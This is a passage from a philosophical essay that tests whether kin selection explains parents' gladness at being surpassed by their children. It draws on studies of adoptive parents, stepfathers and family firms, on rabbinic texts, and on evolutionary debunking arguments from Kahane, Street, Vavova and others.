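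Some doubt that selection favoured menopause. It could be a by-product of longer lives, or a late drawback of traits that make females more fertile when young. *Avoidance of reproductive conflict and the evolution of menopause in chimpanzees* (2025) describes these explanations as still in contention. Menopause also happens regardless of a woman's attitudes, so it is not direct evidence of how parents feel when a child does well.

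### What selection favours and what parents feel

Parents don't do this arithmetic in their heads. Hamilton wrote only that an individual "will seem to value" its neighbours' reproduction according to how closely they are related. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* calls behaviour biologically altruistic if it raises others' reproductive success, whatever the motive. Psychological altruism means caring about other people and helping them for their own sake. A father who hands over his farm because he loves his daughter is a psychological altruist. Selection may explain why fathers love their daughters, but it does not follow that they secretly want to spread their genes.

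Herring gulls accept strange chicks for the first two or three days after hatching and drive them away by the end of the first week, about when chicks become able to wander into other nests. Hamilton thought this timing kept gulls from wasting care on unrelated young. A gull does not need to calculate relatedness, or even know about it, as long as it learns to recognise its own chicks in time. Parental love could work similarly, through feelings that respond to a few familiar signs and that led, on average, to behaviour close to what Hamilton's rule favours.

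Such feelings would reflect the circumstances in which they evolved and may fit present ones badly. The violinist's son will not necessarily have more children because he plays in a national orchestra, and years of training and touring may leave him with fewer. Under Hamilton's rule, his mother has no reason to be pleased if b is zero. Explaining her delight by selection requires the further claim that skill and standing usually helped our ancestors raise more children, so that parents came to take pleasure in a child's success. That claim is plausible but needs its own evidence. So does any explanation of why parents are often glad when they lose little by being surpassed. If being outdone by a child nearly always did parents little harm in the past, they could have evolved a general warmth towards it and resisted only real threats.

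Parents' feelings about being surpassed are also different from the moral belief that they should welcome it. Hamilton's rule concerns what animals do. The argument for AI successors needs that belief to be correct, and a debunker has to explain why parents hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a possible connection, since evolved feelings may influence what people judge to be right, including the common belief that we have special duties to our families. But people can also judge against their feelings.

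### Is it a just-so story?

Critics call an evolutionary explanation a just-so story when someone has fitted it to facts already known. The name comes from Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. The explanation of parents' ease is open to this charge because nobody has measured b or c for a daughter's promotion, so the theory could fit the facts whether or not parents mind being surpassed. If the surveys had found that most parents resent a successful child, an evolutionary psychologist could have said that the cost to them must lie between 5 and 20. Since many parents seem not to mind, the psychologist can say that it must be below 5.

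Hamilton's second paper ends with cases in which animals seem to disregard relatedness. He held that in every such case he knew of, either the observer had misread the situation or the animal had made a biological error. He may have been right each time, but a theory defended this way is hard to test.

The best reply is that the theory makes comparative predictions, which we can check without knowing b and c exactly. Parents should resist more when they would lose a livelihood than when they would lose only bragging rights, more at 45 than at 70, and more when their other children would be harmed. Research on killer whales shows that such predictions can be tested and could fail. Johnstone and Cant's earlier account of menopause relied on females leaving the group they were born in. Female killer whales stay, so Johnstone and Cant had to broaden the account, which a sceptic could call an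 ad hoc fix. But the broader model implied that a female killer whale's relatedness to her group rises with age, and Croft's team could have found that it did not. Nobody seems to have run a similar test on parents who face being displaced.

Philosophers who use debunking arguments sometimes reply that the details of the evolutionary story are unimportant. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* quotes two of them: Guy Kahane, who needs only that some such story is likely to be true, and Katia Vavova, who regards any particular story as replaceable. The paper argues that they must still show that an adequate story is available. Otherwise they can conclude only that if selection explains the belief, then the belief is unjustified. The paper criticizes accounts of how morality in general evolved, and it looks for signs of adaptation such as a trait's presence in all societies,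 a regular pattern of development in childhood, and dedicated brain mechanisms.

Parents' acceptance of being surpassed by their children meets those standards poorly. The surveys of parents with grown children come from Europe and the United States, and no one has looked for a part of the brain devoted to such acceptance. Parental love meets the standards much better, since parental care is widespread among animals and raises few theoretical difficulties. The evidence does not support the idea that selection favoured gladness at being outdone for its own sake, so the safer hypothesis is that selection favoured love for one's children and that the gladness is a by-product.

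### Culture and reflection

Parents could also have learned the attitude. Many Americans grow up hoping that each generation will do better than the last, and a mother who complained about her daughter's success would shock her friends. Fathers might find it much harder to be outdone in a society where sons owed them obedience for life. If culture alone can produce the attitude, explaining it may not require kin selection.

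The usual reply, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that culture and selection can both contribute. Norms that put family first may have caught on partly because people already favoured their relatives. This is reasonable, but it shows only that the two explanations are compatible. To show that selection contributed, one would want evidence from societies with very different ideas about parents and children. If parents in all of them yielded more readily when they were older or had less to lose, teaching alone would be a poor explanation. If acceptance simply followed local custom, selection would explain little more.

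Some parents may accept being surpassed because they have reflected on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that people can reach certain moral judgements by reflection, much as they reach conclusions in physics, without natural selection having determined what they conclude. If a father stops begrudging his daughter a better life than his own because he finds no reason to begrudge it, kin selection isn't needed to explain the change. But the same reasoning applies to his neighbour's daughter. If he finds it harder to be glad for her, as many people probably would, reflection cannot fully explain how he feels about his own.

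## Whether acceptance depends on genetic kinship

If kin selection makes parents glad when their children outdo them, parents should feel differently about unrelated people who do equally well. A father, for example, might be less pleased for a stepson or an apprentice than for a son. Comparing such cases is the closest thing to a test of the evolutionary explanation.

The clearest support for a kin-selection explanation would be evidence that parents welcome being surpassed by their genetic children but resent it from everyone else. If adoptive parents were just as pleased, kin selection could still be the cause. Evolved feelings may respond to the usual signs of relatedness rather than to relatedness itself, as with the herring gulls, so people may come to love any child they raise from early on. Kin selection would less easily explain why a teacher was glad to be outdone by a pupil, who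 is usually well past infancy when they meet and is being raised by other parents. Her gladness would suggest that she learned the attitude from her culture, takes some of the credit, or thinks it good when anyone does well.

No study described here asked the same people how they felt when a genetic child, an adopted child and an unrelated person outdid them. The studies of adopted children and stepchildren measured parental investment, mostly as time and money. Investment is only a proxy for acceptance, since a father can pay for his daughter's degree and then resent her for having one. But parents who pay for an education know that it may take the child past them, so paying only for genetic children would be some evidence that acceptance depends on kinship. Overall, parents seem to give somewhat more to genetic children, but they often give a great deal to adopted children and stepchildren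 too.

### Adopted children

Many scholars who stress biological ties have relied on studies of stepfamilies, where the parents' separation or a death may also have affected the child. *Adoptive Parents, Adaptive Parents*, by the sociologists Laura Hamilton, Cheng and Powell (2007), instead used a large American survey of children in kindergarten and first grade to compare families with two adoptive parents with other families. Adoptive parents invested more than any other group, partly because they were better off. Once the researchers allowed for that, adoptive parents invested about as much as couples raising their biological children.

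This doesn't show that genes make no difference, because adoptive parents may be unusually devoted and might have given even more to a biological child. Couples who adopt have usually wanted a child enough to go through a long process, and agencies turn some applicants away, whereas many biological parents never planned to have a child.

To get round this problem, *Adoption Status and Parental Investments* (Gibby, Wikle and Thomas, 2021) compared adopted and biological children of the same parents. In American time-use data on 1,152 children, parents spent less time each day with their adopted children, including less time alone with them. The researchers also used private schooling as a rough measure of spending, with data on 34,673 children. Nine in ten lived in families that sent either all the siblings to private school or none. In the remaining families, the adopted children were less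 likely to go. Gibby and her co-workers suggest that adoptive parents may look generous in other studies because of who chooses to adopt.

Gibson (2009), in *Differential parental investment in families with both adopted and genetic children*, also studied mixed families and found that parents invested more in the adopted children. These children had spent fewer years in school, were more likely to divorce, and were more likely to have been arrested, to have needed public assistance, and to have required treatment for drug, alcohol or mental health problems. Gibson concluded that the parents were responding to need rather than favouring the adopted children.

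Gibson's result shows that investment can be a poor proxy for acceptance. A parent who pays for her son's drug treatment shows that she cares about him, but not how she would feel if he surpassed her.

Kin selection can accommodate both sets of findings. If parents invest equally in adopted children, the evolved mechanism may respond only to raising a child. If they invest a little less, it may also respond to other signs of kinship, such as resemblance. This flexibility weakens the explanation, because it is hard to think of anything adoptive parents could do that would count strongly against it.

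### Stepchildren

Stepfathers provide a sharper comparison, because researchers can partly separate the effect of genetic kinship from that of a man's relationship with the child's mother. Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster (1999), in *Paternal Care by Genetic Fathers and Stepfathers I*, proposed that a man may look after a child both because he wants the child to do well and because he wants to keep or improve his relationship with the mother. If both reasons count, he should do most for genetic children whose mother he is still with and least for stepchildren whose mother he has parted from.

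The data came from men recruited at the motor vehicle office in Albuquerque, New Mexico, between 1990 and 1993. About 1,325 of them gave interviews lasting two to six hours. The table gives raw averages, not adjusted for income or education.

| What the child received | Genetic child, current partner | Genetic child, former partner | Stepchild, current partner | Stepchild, former partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
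| More than a year of college | 61% | 43% | 39% | 13% |
| Money from the man, if at college | 75% | 55% | 52% | 29% |
| His yearly spending, ages 18–24 | $4,293 | $1,535 | $1,828 | $483 |
| His weekly hours with the child, ages 5–12 | 20.1 | 9.5 | 16.2 | too few cases |

Genetic kinship makes a clear difference. A man's genetic children were 22 percentage points more likely than his stepchildren to have gone to college if he was still with their mother, and 30 points more likely if she was a former partner. But his relationship with the mother mattered nearly as much. College attendance was 18 points lower among genetic children whose mother was a former partner than among those whose mother was a current one, and the same gap among stepchildren was 26 points.

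After accounting for income, education and several other factors, Anderson and colleagues found no detectable difference between men's stepchildren through current partners and their genetic children with former partners, in college attendance or in help paying for it. If a man's generosity depended on relatedness alone, the genetic children should have done much better on both measures.

Part of the apparent effect of genes may come from time spent together. The men in the college analysis had started living with their current partners' children when the children were, on average, eight and a half. Each year of delay was associated with about 0.4 fewer hours a week spent with a stepchild in middle childhood, as one would expect if affection grows from raising a child. The delay had no detectable effect on whether the stepchild went to college, but that analysis included only 152 stepchildren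 and could easily have missed an effect. Some stepchildren also had a genetic father elsewhere who might have paid their college fees.

The kind of man who becomes a stepfather may matter too. *Men's financial expenditures on children* (Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster, 2001), a later analysis of the Albuquerque data, found that men with both genetic children and stepchildren in their current relationships invested similarly in the two. The gap between stepchildren and genetic children seems to disappear when the comparison is made within the same family, whereas in Gibby's study that kind of comparison revealed a gap for adopted children.

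The Albuquerque study left out adopted children, but Laura Hamilton's team found that they fare better than stepchildren. If that is right, genetic relatedness cannot be the reason, because both groups are normally unrelated to the parent in question. Gibson attributes the difference to how the families form. Adoptive parents set out to have a child, while a stepfather usually becomes a parent because the partner he chose already has children.

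### Pupils

The violinist teaches other people's children as well as her own. If one of these other pupils had won the place in the national orchestra, she would probably have been delighted, and genetic kinship could not explain her delight. Pupils also resemble the machines in Moravec's argument, which inherit people's skills and values but not their genes.

The Talmud, the central collection of rabbinic law and debate, groups students with children in this respect. In Steinsaltz Center's *Sanhedrin Daf 105b*, an edition of the page with translation and commentary, Rav Yosei bar Ḥoni says that a person is jealous of everyone except his son and his student. The English version adds an explanation that is not in the original text: their success reflects well on him. This is close to what Tesser called reflection. Ohr Somayach's *Sanhedrin 100* takes the saying to be about a child or student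 who surpasses the older person.

The Talmud supports the saying with stories from the Bible. King David's servants told him they hoped his son Solomon's throne would be greater than his own. The prophet Elisha asked his teacher Elijah for a double portion of his spirit. Moses laid both hands on his successor Joshua, though God had told him to lay only one. All three older men were near the end of their lives, when they had little left to lose by being surpassed.

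Not all the rabbis on the page agree. Rava asks whether it was proper to tell a king that his son would be greater than he was, and Rabba bar Mari answers that the servants meant only a throne like David's. The medieval commentator Rashi explains that hearing his son would be greater would have upset David, so at least some readers thought that even a father might mind.

Another rabbinic story casts doubt on the saying as it applies to pupils. In the Steinsaltz Center's version, Moses asks God to let Joshua take over his position so that Moses can stay alive, and God tells him to serve Joshua as Joshua had served him. In Reconstructing Judaism's *Midrashim on Death of Moses* (2022), the people ask Moses to teach them, but he says he no longer has the authority, and a divine voice tells them to learn from Joshua. In both versions, a pillar of cloud then comes between the two men. When it lifts,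 Moses asks what God said, and Joshua asks in return whether he had known what God used to say to Moses. Moses cries out that he would rather die a hundred times than feel envy once.

Zweig, a rabbi who has lectured on the apparent contradiction, says Moses was jealous because he had held a position, which seems right. Moses could bless a successor with both hands while he was still the leader, but he could not bear to walk beside Joshua as his attendant. He accepted being surpassed, or at least the prospect of it, but suffered when he was displaced.

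These stories and the proverb are much weaker evidence than a survey, but they suggest that people noticed long ago that teachers can feel about pupils much as parents feel about children. If the proverb is accurate, it also counts against the explanation that parents and teachers accept being surpassed simply because they think it good when others do well, since such people would not be jealous of everybody else. Shared credit fits better, because a teacher has helped to make the pupil who overtakes her.

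Research on mentors could test this by comparing how the same person feels when overtaken by her own protégé and by a colleague's protégé of the same age and ability. If she minded only when the colleague's protégé overtook her, she would probably be taking credit for her own protégé's success. But teaching someone for years may also create a bond like a parent's, so it would help to include protégés whom she had taught only briefly but whose success owed a great deal to her.

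### Heirs to the family firm

A chief executive who steps down for his child gives up his salary and authority, so the child displaces him whether or not the child is better at the job.

Some founders are evidently slow to step down. Pérez-González (2006), in *Inherited Control and Firm Performance*, cites research by Johnson and colleagues showing that share prices tend to rise when a founder who is still chief executive dies suddenly. Investors seem to have thought that such founders were holding their firms back. But a second study he cites, on the deaths of large shareholders, found that whether the shareholder was a founder made no significant difference. Neither study examined whether founders give way more readily to their children than to strangers, so a founder's reluctance alone is not evidence about kinship.

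Pérez-González studied 335 changes of chief executive at listed American companies with a large shareholder or a family involved. In 122 of them, the new chief executive was related by blood or marriage to the old one, to a founder or to a large shareholder. These family successors were on average eight years younger than the others when they took over. Within three years, the return on assets at their firms was 14% lower than at firms that had promoted an unrelated person.

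Pérez-González used admission to a selective college as a rough sign of ability, and nearly all of this shortfall came from heirs who had not attended one. Returns were about 25% lower in those 54 cases, while firms run by heirs from selective colleges did not do significantly worse than firms run by outsiders. This suggests that some families chose relatives who would not have won the job in open competition. Because the study counts relatives by marriage as family, its results are evidence about family ties in general rather than shared genes.

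A plain comparison of this kind can mislead, because families may keep some sorts of firm for themselves and hire outsiders for others. In *Inside the Family Firm* (2007), the economists Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues dealt with the problem by using Danish data on whether the departing chief's first child was a boy or a girl. Firms are more likely to stay under family management if the first child was a boy. Since the child's sex is a matter of chance, it should have no other connection with how well the firm does. One can then estimate the effect of a family succession as

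effect = (Y₁ − Y₀) / (F₁ − F₀)

where Y is the average change in profitability, F is the share of firms that pass to a relative, and the subscripts 1 and 0 stand for firms where the first child was a boy and a girl. Suppose that 40% of the first group and 30% of the second pass to a relative, and that profitability falls by half a point more in the first group. Only one firm in ten has a different kind of successor because of the child's sex, so each family succession must have cost about five points.

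In the plain comparison, operating return on assets fell by 1.4 percentage points at firms that passed to a relative, compared with firms that did not. That drop is more than a fifth of the average return of 6.5%. The method based on the first child's sex gave a loss of at least four points. This could be an overestimate if chief executives with a first-born son had run their firms differently for years in the hope that he would take over. It also applies only to firms where the child's sex affected the choice of successor.

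Heirs may manage badly because they have too little work experience outside the family firm. Kustec, Ostergaard and Sasson (2024), in *Underperformance in Family Successions*, found that 45% of family successors had never worked full-time anywhere else. Those with outside experience performed as well as professional managers. This makes it less likely that kinship itself makes relatives worse managers.

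These studies show little about how parents react to being surpassed. A founder who gives his job to a less capable son has accepted being displaced without being surpassed. He may even find this easier than handing the job to someone who will expose his mistakes. Family firms do show that many parents will give a child something valuable, at some cost, even when a stranger could have used it better.

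### Bias or loyalty

Suppose the owner of a furniture company hands it to her son, although it would earn more under another candidate. If her only reason for believing that he is the better manager is that he is her son, she is biased. But she may know that the other candidate is more capable and still prefer her son, perhaps because he has worked there since he was sixteen and she promised him the company. In that case she hasn't misjudged anyone's ability, and loyalty seems a good reason for giving away something that belongs to her.

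The fall in profits is the same in both cases, so it can't show which kind of owner is more common. To find out, researchers would have to ask owners to predict how each candidate would perform and compare the predictions with the results. Some owners may also expect a relative to take a longer view or to keep the trust of the staff. A fall in profits within three years counts against those expectations, but three years is a short time to judge someone chosen for the long term.

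A mother may give up her own money out of loyalty to her son, but she needs a better reason to give up other people's. Pérez-González reports that founding families hold an average of 18% of the shares in the Standard & Poor's 500 companies they still partly own. If a family with that share appoints a poor manager and the company loses a million dollars in value, the family loses $180,000 and the other shareholders lose $820,000.

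Loyalty also doesn't easily explain the Danish preference for sons. A daughter is as closely related to her parents as a son is, and they presumably owe her as much. Some daughters may not have wanted the job, and some parents may have thought that customers or staff would accept a man more easily. But if a father who would have stepped aside for a son brings in an outsider because his first child was a girl, neither relatedness nor loyalty explains his choice. Local custom is a more likely explanation, and it may influence both which children parents allow to take over and whose success they are glad of.

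## The debunking argument, premise by premise

Kin selection may well partly explain why parents are glad when their children outdo them, although the evidence on adopted children, stepchildren and pupils suggests that it is not the full explanation. But even a full explanation of the gladness would not undermine premise 1, the claim that parents are right to welcome being surpassed. A debunker must also show that a belief with this origin lacks support.

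### The form of the argument

Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives an example of a bad argument from the causes of a belief. A medical theory traces Karl Marx's views on alienation to an agonising skin disease that supposedly makes people loathe themselves. Even if the theory is right, anyone who wants to reject Marx's views still has to find a flaw in the reasons he gave for them. But if a woman forms a belief by flipping a coin, she can't justifiably keep it once she realises where it came from, because the coin has no connection with the truth.

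What matters to Kahane is whether the belief came from a truth-tracking process, one that tends to yield a belief because it is true. He calls any other process "off track", and he gives debunking arguments a general form:

Causal premise: X explains S's belief that p.

Epistemic premise: X is an off-track process.

Conclusion: S's belief that p is unjustified.

In the evolutionary version, p is a claim about what is good or right, S believes it because of an intuition (a judgement that seems true without any argument), and X is the evolutionary process that gave S the intuition. Intuitions are a natural target because the reasons people give for a moral belief eventually rest on them. The violinist can say that her son's success is good because it is good for him. If someone asks why it matters what is good for him, she can probably offer only her conviction that it does. If a debunker undermines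 that conviction, nothing else supports the belief.

Richard Joyce, a philosopher who has used this kind of argument against moral beliefs in general, explains it with imaginary pills. Sinclair quotes the passage in *Belief Pills and the Possibility of Moral Epistemology*. One pill makes people believe that Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo, and another makes them believe that he lost. If you have always believed that he lost, and then discover that someone once slipped you the second pill, Joyce thinks your belief should go on "the dubious list", though the discovery does not show that the belief is false. Napoleon did lose, but the pill would have made you believe so even if he had won, so your conviction is not evidence of what happened.

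After taking the pill, you could check your belief about Waterloo by reading a history of the battle. The violinist has no similar way to check whether her son's success is good, so debunking may do more lasting damage to a moral intuition than to a historical belief.

Street (2006) applies this sort of reasoning to parents, among others, in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. She lists six widely accepted judgements, including that we have greater obligations to help our own children than to help complete strangers, and that a family member's interests give us a reason to act. She attributes these two to kin selection. Creatures that took kinship as a reason to harm someone would have attacked their own young and soon died out.

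On Street's account, selection gave our ancestors unreflective tendencies rather than finished moral judgements. They felt that a situation called for a certain response, as a bird does when it feels a pull to feed its chicks. Much later, people who could speak and reflect endorsed many of these tendencies as judgements. Street offers the evolutionary details as speculation and makes her philosophical conclusions conditional on them. Her examples do not include being outdone by one's child, so applying the argument to that case takes an extra step.

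### What a glad parent believes

Gladness is a feeling, and a feeling cannot be unjustified in the way a belief can. But people who are glad about something usually take it to be good, and they can be wrong about that. The violinist would probably put her view by saying, "It is good that my child surpasses me." That sentence could express at least three different judgements:

- My child's flourishing is good.
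- I have no claim to remain superior.
- The abler person should take over.

A person can hold any of these attitudes without the others. A king may want his son to flourish and still expect to be remembered as the greater of the two. A surgeon whose hands have begun to shake may think a more skilled colleague should take over, without caring much how the colleague's life goes.

Kin selection best explains the judgement that one's child's flourishing is good. That judgement is close to the items on Street's list, and parental care is common among animals. Even here, kin selection mainly explains why the son's flourishing matters so much to his mother. A neighbour can agree that it is good without feeling anything like her delight. Whether a debunker can remove only the extra weight that parents give their own children is a separate dispute. On this reading, the mother is glad that her son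 is doing well, and it is incidental that he has surpassed her.

The judgement that one has no claim to remain superior is harder to explain in this way. Relatedness might lead a mother to waive a claim in her son's favour, but it would not lead her to think that she never had one. Evolution may even work against this judgement. Skarsaune's *Darwin and Moral Realism* includes social status among the things that selection probably led us to enjoy, along with food, sex and our children's welfare. When a child's rise leaves the parent worse off, there is also a range of losses over which selection favours a parent who holds on to their superior position.

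Kin selection explains least well the judgement that the more capable person should take over. Parents who believe this must sometimes pass over their own child for a more capable stranger, but kin selection would lead us to expect them to prefer the child, as many owners of family firms seem to. The belief more likely comes from seeing what happens when incompetent people are in charge.

So the debunking argument is strongest against the judgement about flourishing and has little force against the other two. But this doesn't help anyone who hoped to support those two by pointing to glad parents. If the violinist is glad because she loves her son, her gladness is not evidence that the more able should take over, even if her love is a good guide to other things.

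### Testing the causal premise

Every full explanation of a belief includes some "off-track" causes, which have nothing to do with whether the belief is true. Kahane notes that if Einstein had been more gifted at music, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity. That does not count against relativity, because Einstein also had scientific reasons for believing it. A debunking argument works only if the off-track cause excludes any cause that tracks the truth.

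A mother's love may be more like Einstein's lack of musical talent than like Joyce's pill. The violinist has watched her son closely for twenty-two years because she loves him, and this may make her well placed to see what is good in his life. If so, kin selection explains why she paid attention, but what she noticed also helps explain her belief.

Sinclair reports Joyce's answer to the point about partial causes. Suppose the pill only makes you form some beliefs or other about Napoleon, and what you believe is determined by random events around you that don't involve him. The pill is now only part of the cause, but your beliefs are no better. This shows that other causes help only if they have some connection with the truth.

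For parents, the other causes do seem to have such a connection. The mothers Carr studied weighed what their daughters had given up for success instead of simply approving of the success. Some of this may have been self-protection, but people would not judge this way if relatedness and success alone determined their judgments.

Kahane describes a doting mother who thinks whatever her son does is admirable, and who would think the same if he had done the opposite. To test how closely ordinary parents resemble her, one could ask how they would feel if a child surpassed them by cheating or by rising to the top of a criminal gang. If they would be just as glad, their approval has little to do with whether the success is good, but if they would be ashamed, they are judging by something besides kinship and rank.

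Parents' gladness at being surpassed is probably only a by-product of parental love, but the debunking argument still applies. Kahane argues that an accidental evolutionary origin undermines a belief even more than direct selection does, because it is more like flipping a coin.

Parents can also reflect, like the father who stops begrudging his daughter a better life than his own because he can find no reason to. Street considers the suggestion that reflection corrects for evolution's influence on our values. She compares someone whose values were shaped by selection to a sailor who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides determine the course. Reflection would then be like using a compass and steering a little. She replies that we can only test some of our value judgements against others, so if selection has contaminated them all, we are using contaminated judgements to assess other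 contaminated judgements.

This reply works only for someone who thinks the contamination is nearly total. A debunker who blames kin selection alone can't say that it also produced the father's sense of fairness, which may be what changed his mind. To dismiss his reflection, the debunker would also have to explain where that sense came from, and the argument would then cover much more than parents' feelings about their children.

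Culture is a less promising defence. If the violinist is glad only because she grew up where every generation hopes to see the next do better, the evolutionary debunker has identified the wrong cause, but her belief may still be open to debunking. The philosopher Roger Crisp, whom Kahane quotes, advises us to ask whether any given intuition is just a product of our upbringing. Street likewise says that one could build an argument like hers around any sufficiently powerful cause of our values. A custom would give the belief some support if people had adopted it for good reasons, for example because they had seen the misery in families where fathers held back their grown sons.

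### The outsider who blames an envious parent

People other than parents also think that parents should welcome a child's success. Suppose the violinist had sulked when her son won his place, and a colleague in her orchestra thought less of her for it. The colleague is not related to her or her son, so kin selection does not directly explain his judgement. If the judgement is sound, premise 1 has some support that does not come from parents' feelings.

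A debunker could look for a different evolutionary explanation. Street traces several of our judgements about people outside the family, such as that altruists deserve admiration, to reciprocal altruism. On this theory, selection can favour helping non-relatives who are likely to help in return. A woman who can't be generous even to her own son may seem unlikely to return a friend's help, so perhaps selection disposed people to disapprove of her. But this is a guess, with much less support than the claim that selection made parents love their children.

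Another possibility is that the colleague has children and imagined how he would feel in her place. His judgement would then have the same origin as a glad parent's. Researchers could test this by putting the case to people who have no children, and to people in societies where sons owe their fathers lifelong obedience.

If evolution fully explains both the parent's judgement and the colleague's, their agreement is no evidence that either is right. But the debunker then needs both explanations to be correct. The colleague would probably also blame a teacher who envied her pupil. If so, his complaint is that nobody has a claim to remain superior, and kin selection explains that judgement poorly.

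### Testing the epistemic premise

Even if kin selection fully explains why parents think their children's flourishing is good, the debunker must still show that selection does not track moral truth. Street argues for this with a dilemma for realists, who hold that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes.

A realist can say that selection had no relation to the truth about value, but then our judgements could be mostly right only by extraordinary luck. A realist who says there was a relation has to explain it. The obvious explanation, which Street calls the tracking account, is that our ancestors did better if they could grasp what was really good.

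Sharon Street thinks the adaptive link account explains our moral judgments better than the tracking account, which says we evolved to recognize moral truths. On the adaptive link account, people who judged that they should care for their children tended to care for them, and so left more children. This explanation is simpler because it doesn't refer to moral truths. It is also clearer. We can see why it helps an animal to notice a fire or a predator, but it is harder to see why noticing a moral truth would help, since moral truths can't physically harm anyone. The account can also explain tendencies that realists consider wrong. People tend to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group, and a realist who thinks this wrong can hardly say that we evolved the tendency because it is right.

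It is hard to find a better explanation of parental love than the adaptive link account. An ancestor who fed her children would have had more grandchildren than one who didn't, whether or not the children's lives had any value.

But a belief can be justified even if the explanation of it leaves out moral truth. Sinclair points out that we are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise does not help cause the belief. He also describes someone who judges an act of torture wrong because it causes unwanted agony. If the agony makes the act wrong, then had the act not been wrong, there would have been no agony, and the person would not have judged it wrong. The judgement therefore depends on the moral truth, even though the explanation of it includes only agony and an evolved moral capacity.

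The same could be true of the violinist. If she thinks her son's success is good because it makes his life go well, and that is what makes it good, her judgement would change if the truth did. This assumes something about what makes success good. Sinclair thinks such an assumption is legitimate when one is only testing whether the debunker's conclusion follows, because the debunker has to show that people would have judged the same way whatever the truth was.

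### Third-factor replies

Some realists accept that selection did not detect moral truths but argue that it still brought us close to them. Philosophical Disquisitions (2010), a philosophy blog, explains the idea by noting that when two sets of facts match, one may consist of the other, one may cause the other, or a third factor may be responsible for both. Two clocks, for example, can agree because someone set both by the radio.

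Enoch (2010), in *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, thinks that the hardest task for realists is to explain why our beliefs about what we should do match the independent truths. His third factor is survival. Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

(1) Survival is, by and large, better than the alternative.

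(2) Selection gave us beliefs and attitudes that helped us survive, so we came to value survival and what promotes it.

(3) So much of what we came to value really is good, and our beliefs are at least somewhat in line with the truth.

None of our ancestors needed to perceive that survival is good. If Enoch is right, parents who want their children to live are right to want it. But a child doesn't need a place in a national orchestra to survive, so a parent who wants to defend being glad about one must either assume more than Enoch does or argue from his premise that survival is good.

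Wielenberg, another realist whom Vavova discusses, assumes that creatures like us have rights. Believing that one has rights requires grasping the concept, which takes advanced mental abilities, and creatures with such abilities have rights. Selection for those abilities therefore produced creatures that have rights and can correctly believe that they do.

Applied to families, this would at most show that a daughter who believes she has rights is correct. If we add the moral assumption that her rights include making the most of her talents, then her parents have no claim to hold her back. Even so, they may have no reason to be glad that she has overtaken them.

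Skarsaune avoids asserting any moral claim by considering two cases. Let P be the claim that pleasure is usually good, and pain usually bad, for the person who feels it. Suppose P is true. Selection made whatever helped us reproduce pleasant, and so led us to value it. Since pleasure is usually good, what we came to value in this way is usually good too. Now suppose P is false. Then many of our value judgements are false whatever their origin, including the judgement that a headache is a reason to take an aspirin. Realists can admit that evolution would then have misled us, because we would be badly wrong anyway.

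Skarsaune's argument supports parents who mind being surpassed as well as parents who are glad. P concerns what is good for the person who feels the pleasure. Skarsaune counts children's welfare among our evolved pleasures, so P implies that the violinist benefits from her son's success, because she enjoys it, but not that he does. Skarsaune also lists status. By the same reasoning, a father who enjoys being the best chess player in the family has something good, and he loses it when his daughter beats him.

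The usual objection to third-factor replies is that they beg the question. Enoch assumes that survival is good, and Wielenberg assumes that we have rights, but the debunker has called both beliefs into doubt. Vavova compares the debunker to an optometrist whose tests suggest that you can't tell blue from green. You can't answer the optometrist by looking at a wall and insisting that it is green. Wielenberg replies that debunkers claim we would lack moral knowledge even if there were moral truths, so we may assume that there are some. Vavova finds it less clear that we may also assume what those truths are. Skarsaune's argument is less open to the objection, but a parent who wants to know whether she is right still has to find out which of the two cases she is in.

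The force of the objection against parents depends on what they assume. It would be circular for them to defend the belief that their own child's flourishing is good by assuming that it is. But if they assume that anyone's flourishing is good, including a stranger's, it follows that the flourishing of the violinist's son is good. A debunker who attacks only beliefs that come from kin selection has given no reason to reject that assumption. This defence works, but it doesn't use the mother's intuition, and a stranger could offer it too.

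### What the debunker may assume

The debunker must also assume some principle about when to give up a belief, and Vavova's *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking* distinguishes two. Under the first, we must give up a belief if we have no good reason, independent of the beliefs in question, to think it true. This would rule out far too much, including trust in our senses, since any evidence that they are reliable comes through them. Under the second, we must give up a belief if we have good reason to think it mistaken. This is much more plausible, but it requires the debunker to produce evidence of error.

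The debunker has to show that the beliefs selection favoured differ from the true ones, which is impossible without some idea of which moral beliefs are true. Vavova gives the example of racism. Selection may have favoured suspicion of people who look different, and we regard this as a distorting influence because we already think racial discrimination is wrong. If the debunker allows no moral assumptions, then for all anyone knows, morality might be about having as many descendants as possible, and selection would have favoured true moral beliefs. If the debunker allows some, realists can rely on their own moral assumptions too.

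This objection is most damaging to arguments against morality as a whole. Vavova's rule of thumb is that the more beliefs a debunking argument challenges, the weaker it can be, because it leaves us fewer to use in assessing the evidence. She compares two people who disagree with you about abortion. Anne shares the rest of your moral views, while Clarisse disagrees with you about every moral question. Anne gives you more reason to doubt yourself, because you can use the views you share to consider whether you are wrong.

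Someone who wants to debunk only parents' gladness at being surpassed is in Anne's position. They can assume that it is wrong to give a public post to an unqualified son, and point out that parental love tempts people to do it. That is independent evidence that parental love sometimes distorts judgement. But it isn't evidence that parents are wrong to be glad at being surpassed, because parents who favour their children unfairly may still be right to be glad when a child outdoes them fairly.

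Vavova also suspects that the evolutionary part of a narrow debunking argument is usually unnecessary. Studies have found that people judging otherwise identical CVs tend to favour those with stereotypically white names over those with stereotypically black ones. Anyone who thinks race is irrelevant to the job already has reason to distrust such judgements, whatever caused them.

One could test parents similarly by asking them how impressive a promotion is, sometimes giving their own child's name and sometimes a stranger's. A father who found the same promotion remarkable in one case and ordinary in the other should doubt his estimate of it, even without considering kin selection. Whether he should also be less glad is a separate question, since he might reasonably care more about his own child's promotion without thinking it more impressive.

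### Why realists have more to fear

Kahane points out that these arguments assume that facts about value do not depend on our attitudes, an assumption that people who use the arguments often overlook. If there are such independent facts, our attitudes can be wrong about them, so it matters whether the process that shaped our attitudes tended to make them accurate. If value depends on our attitudes, there are no independent facts for them to get wrong. Street wants her dilemma to lead people to antirealism, the view that value does depend on our attitudes.

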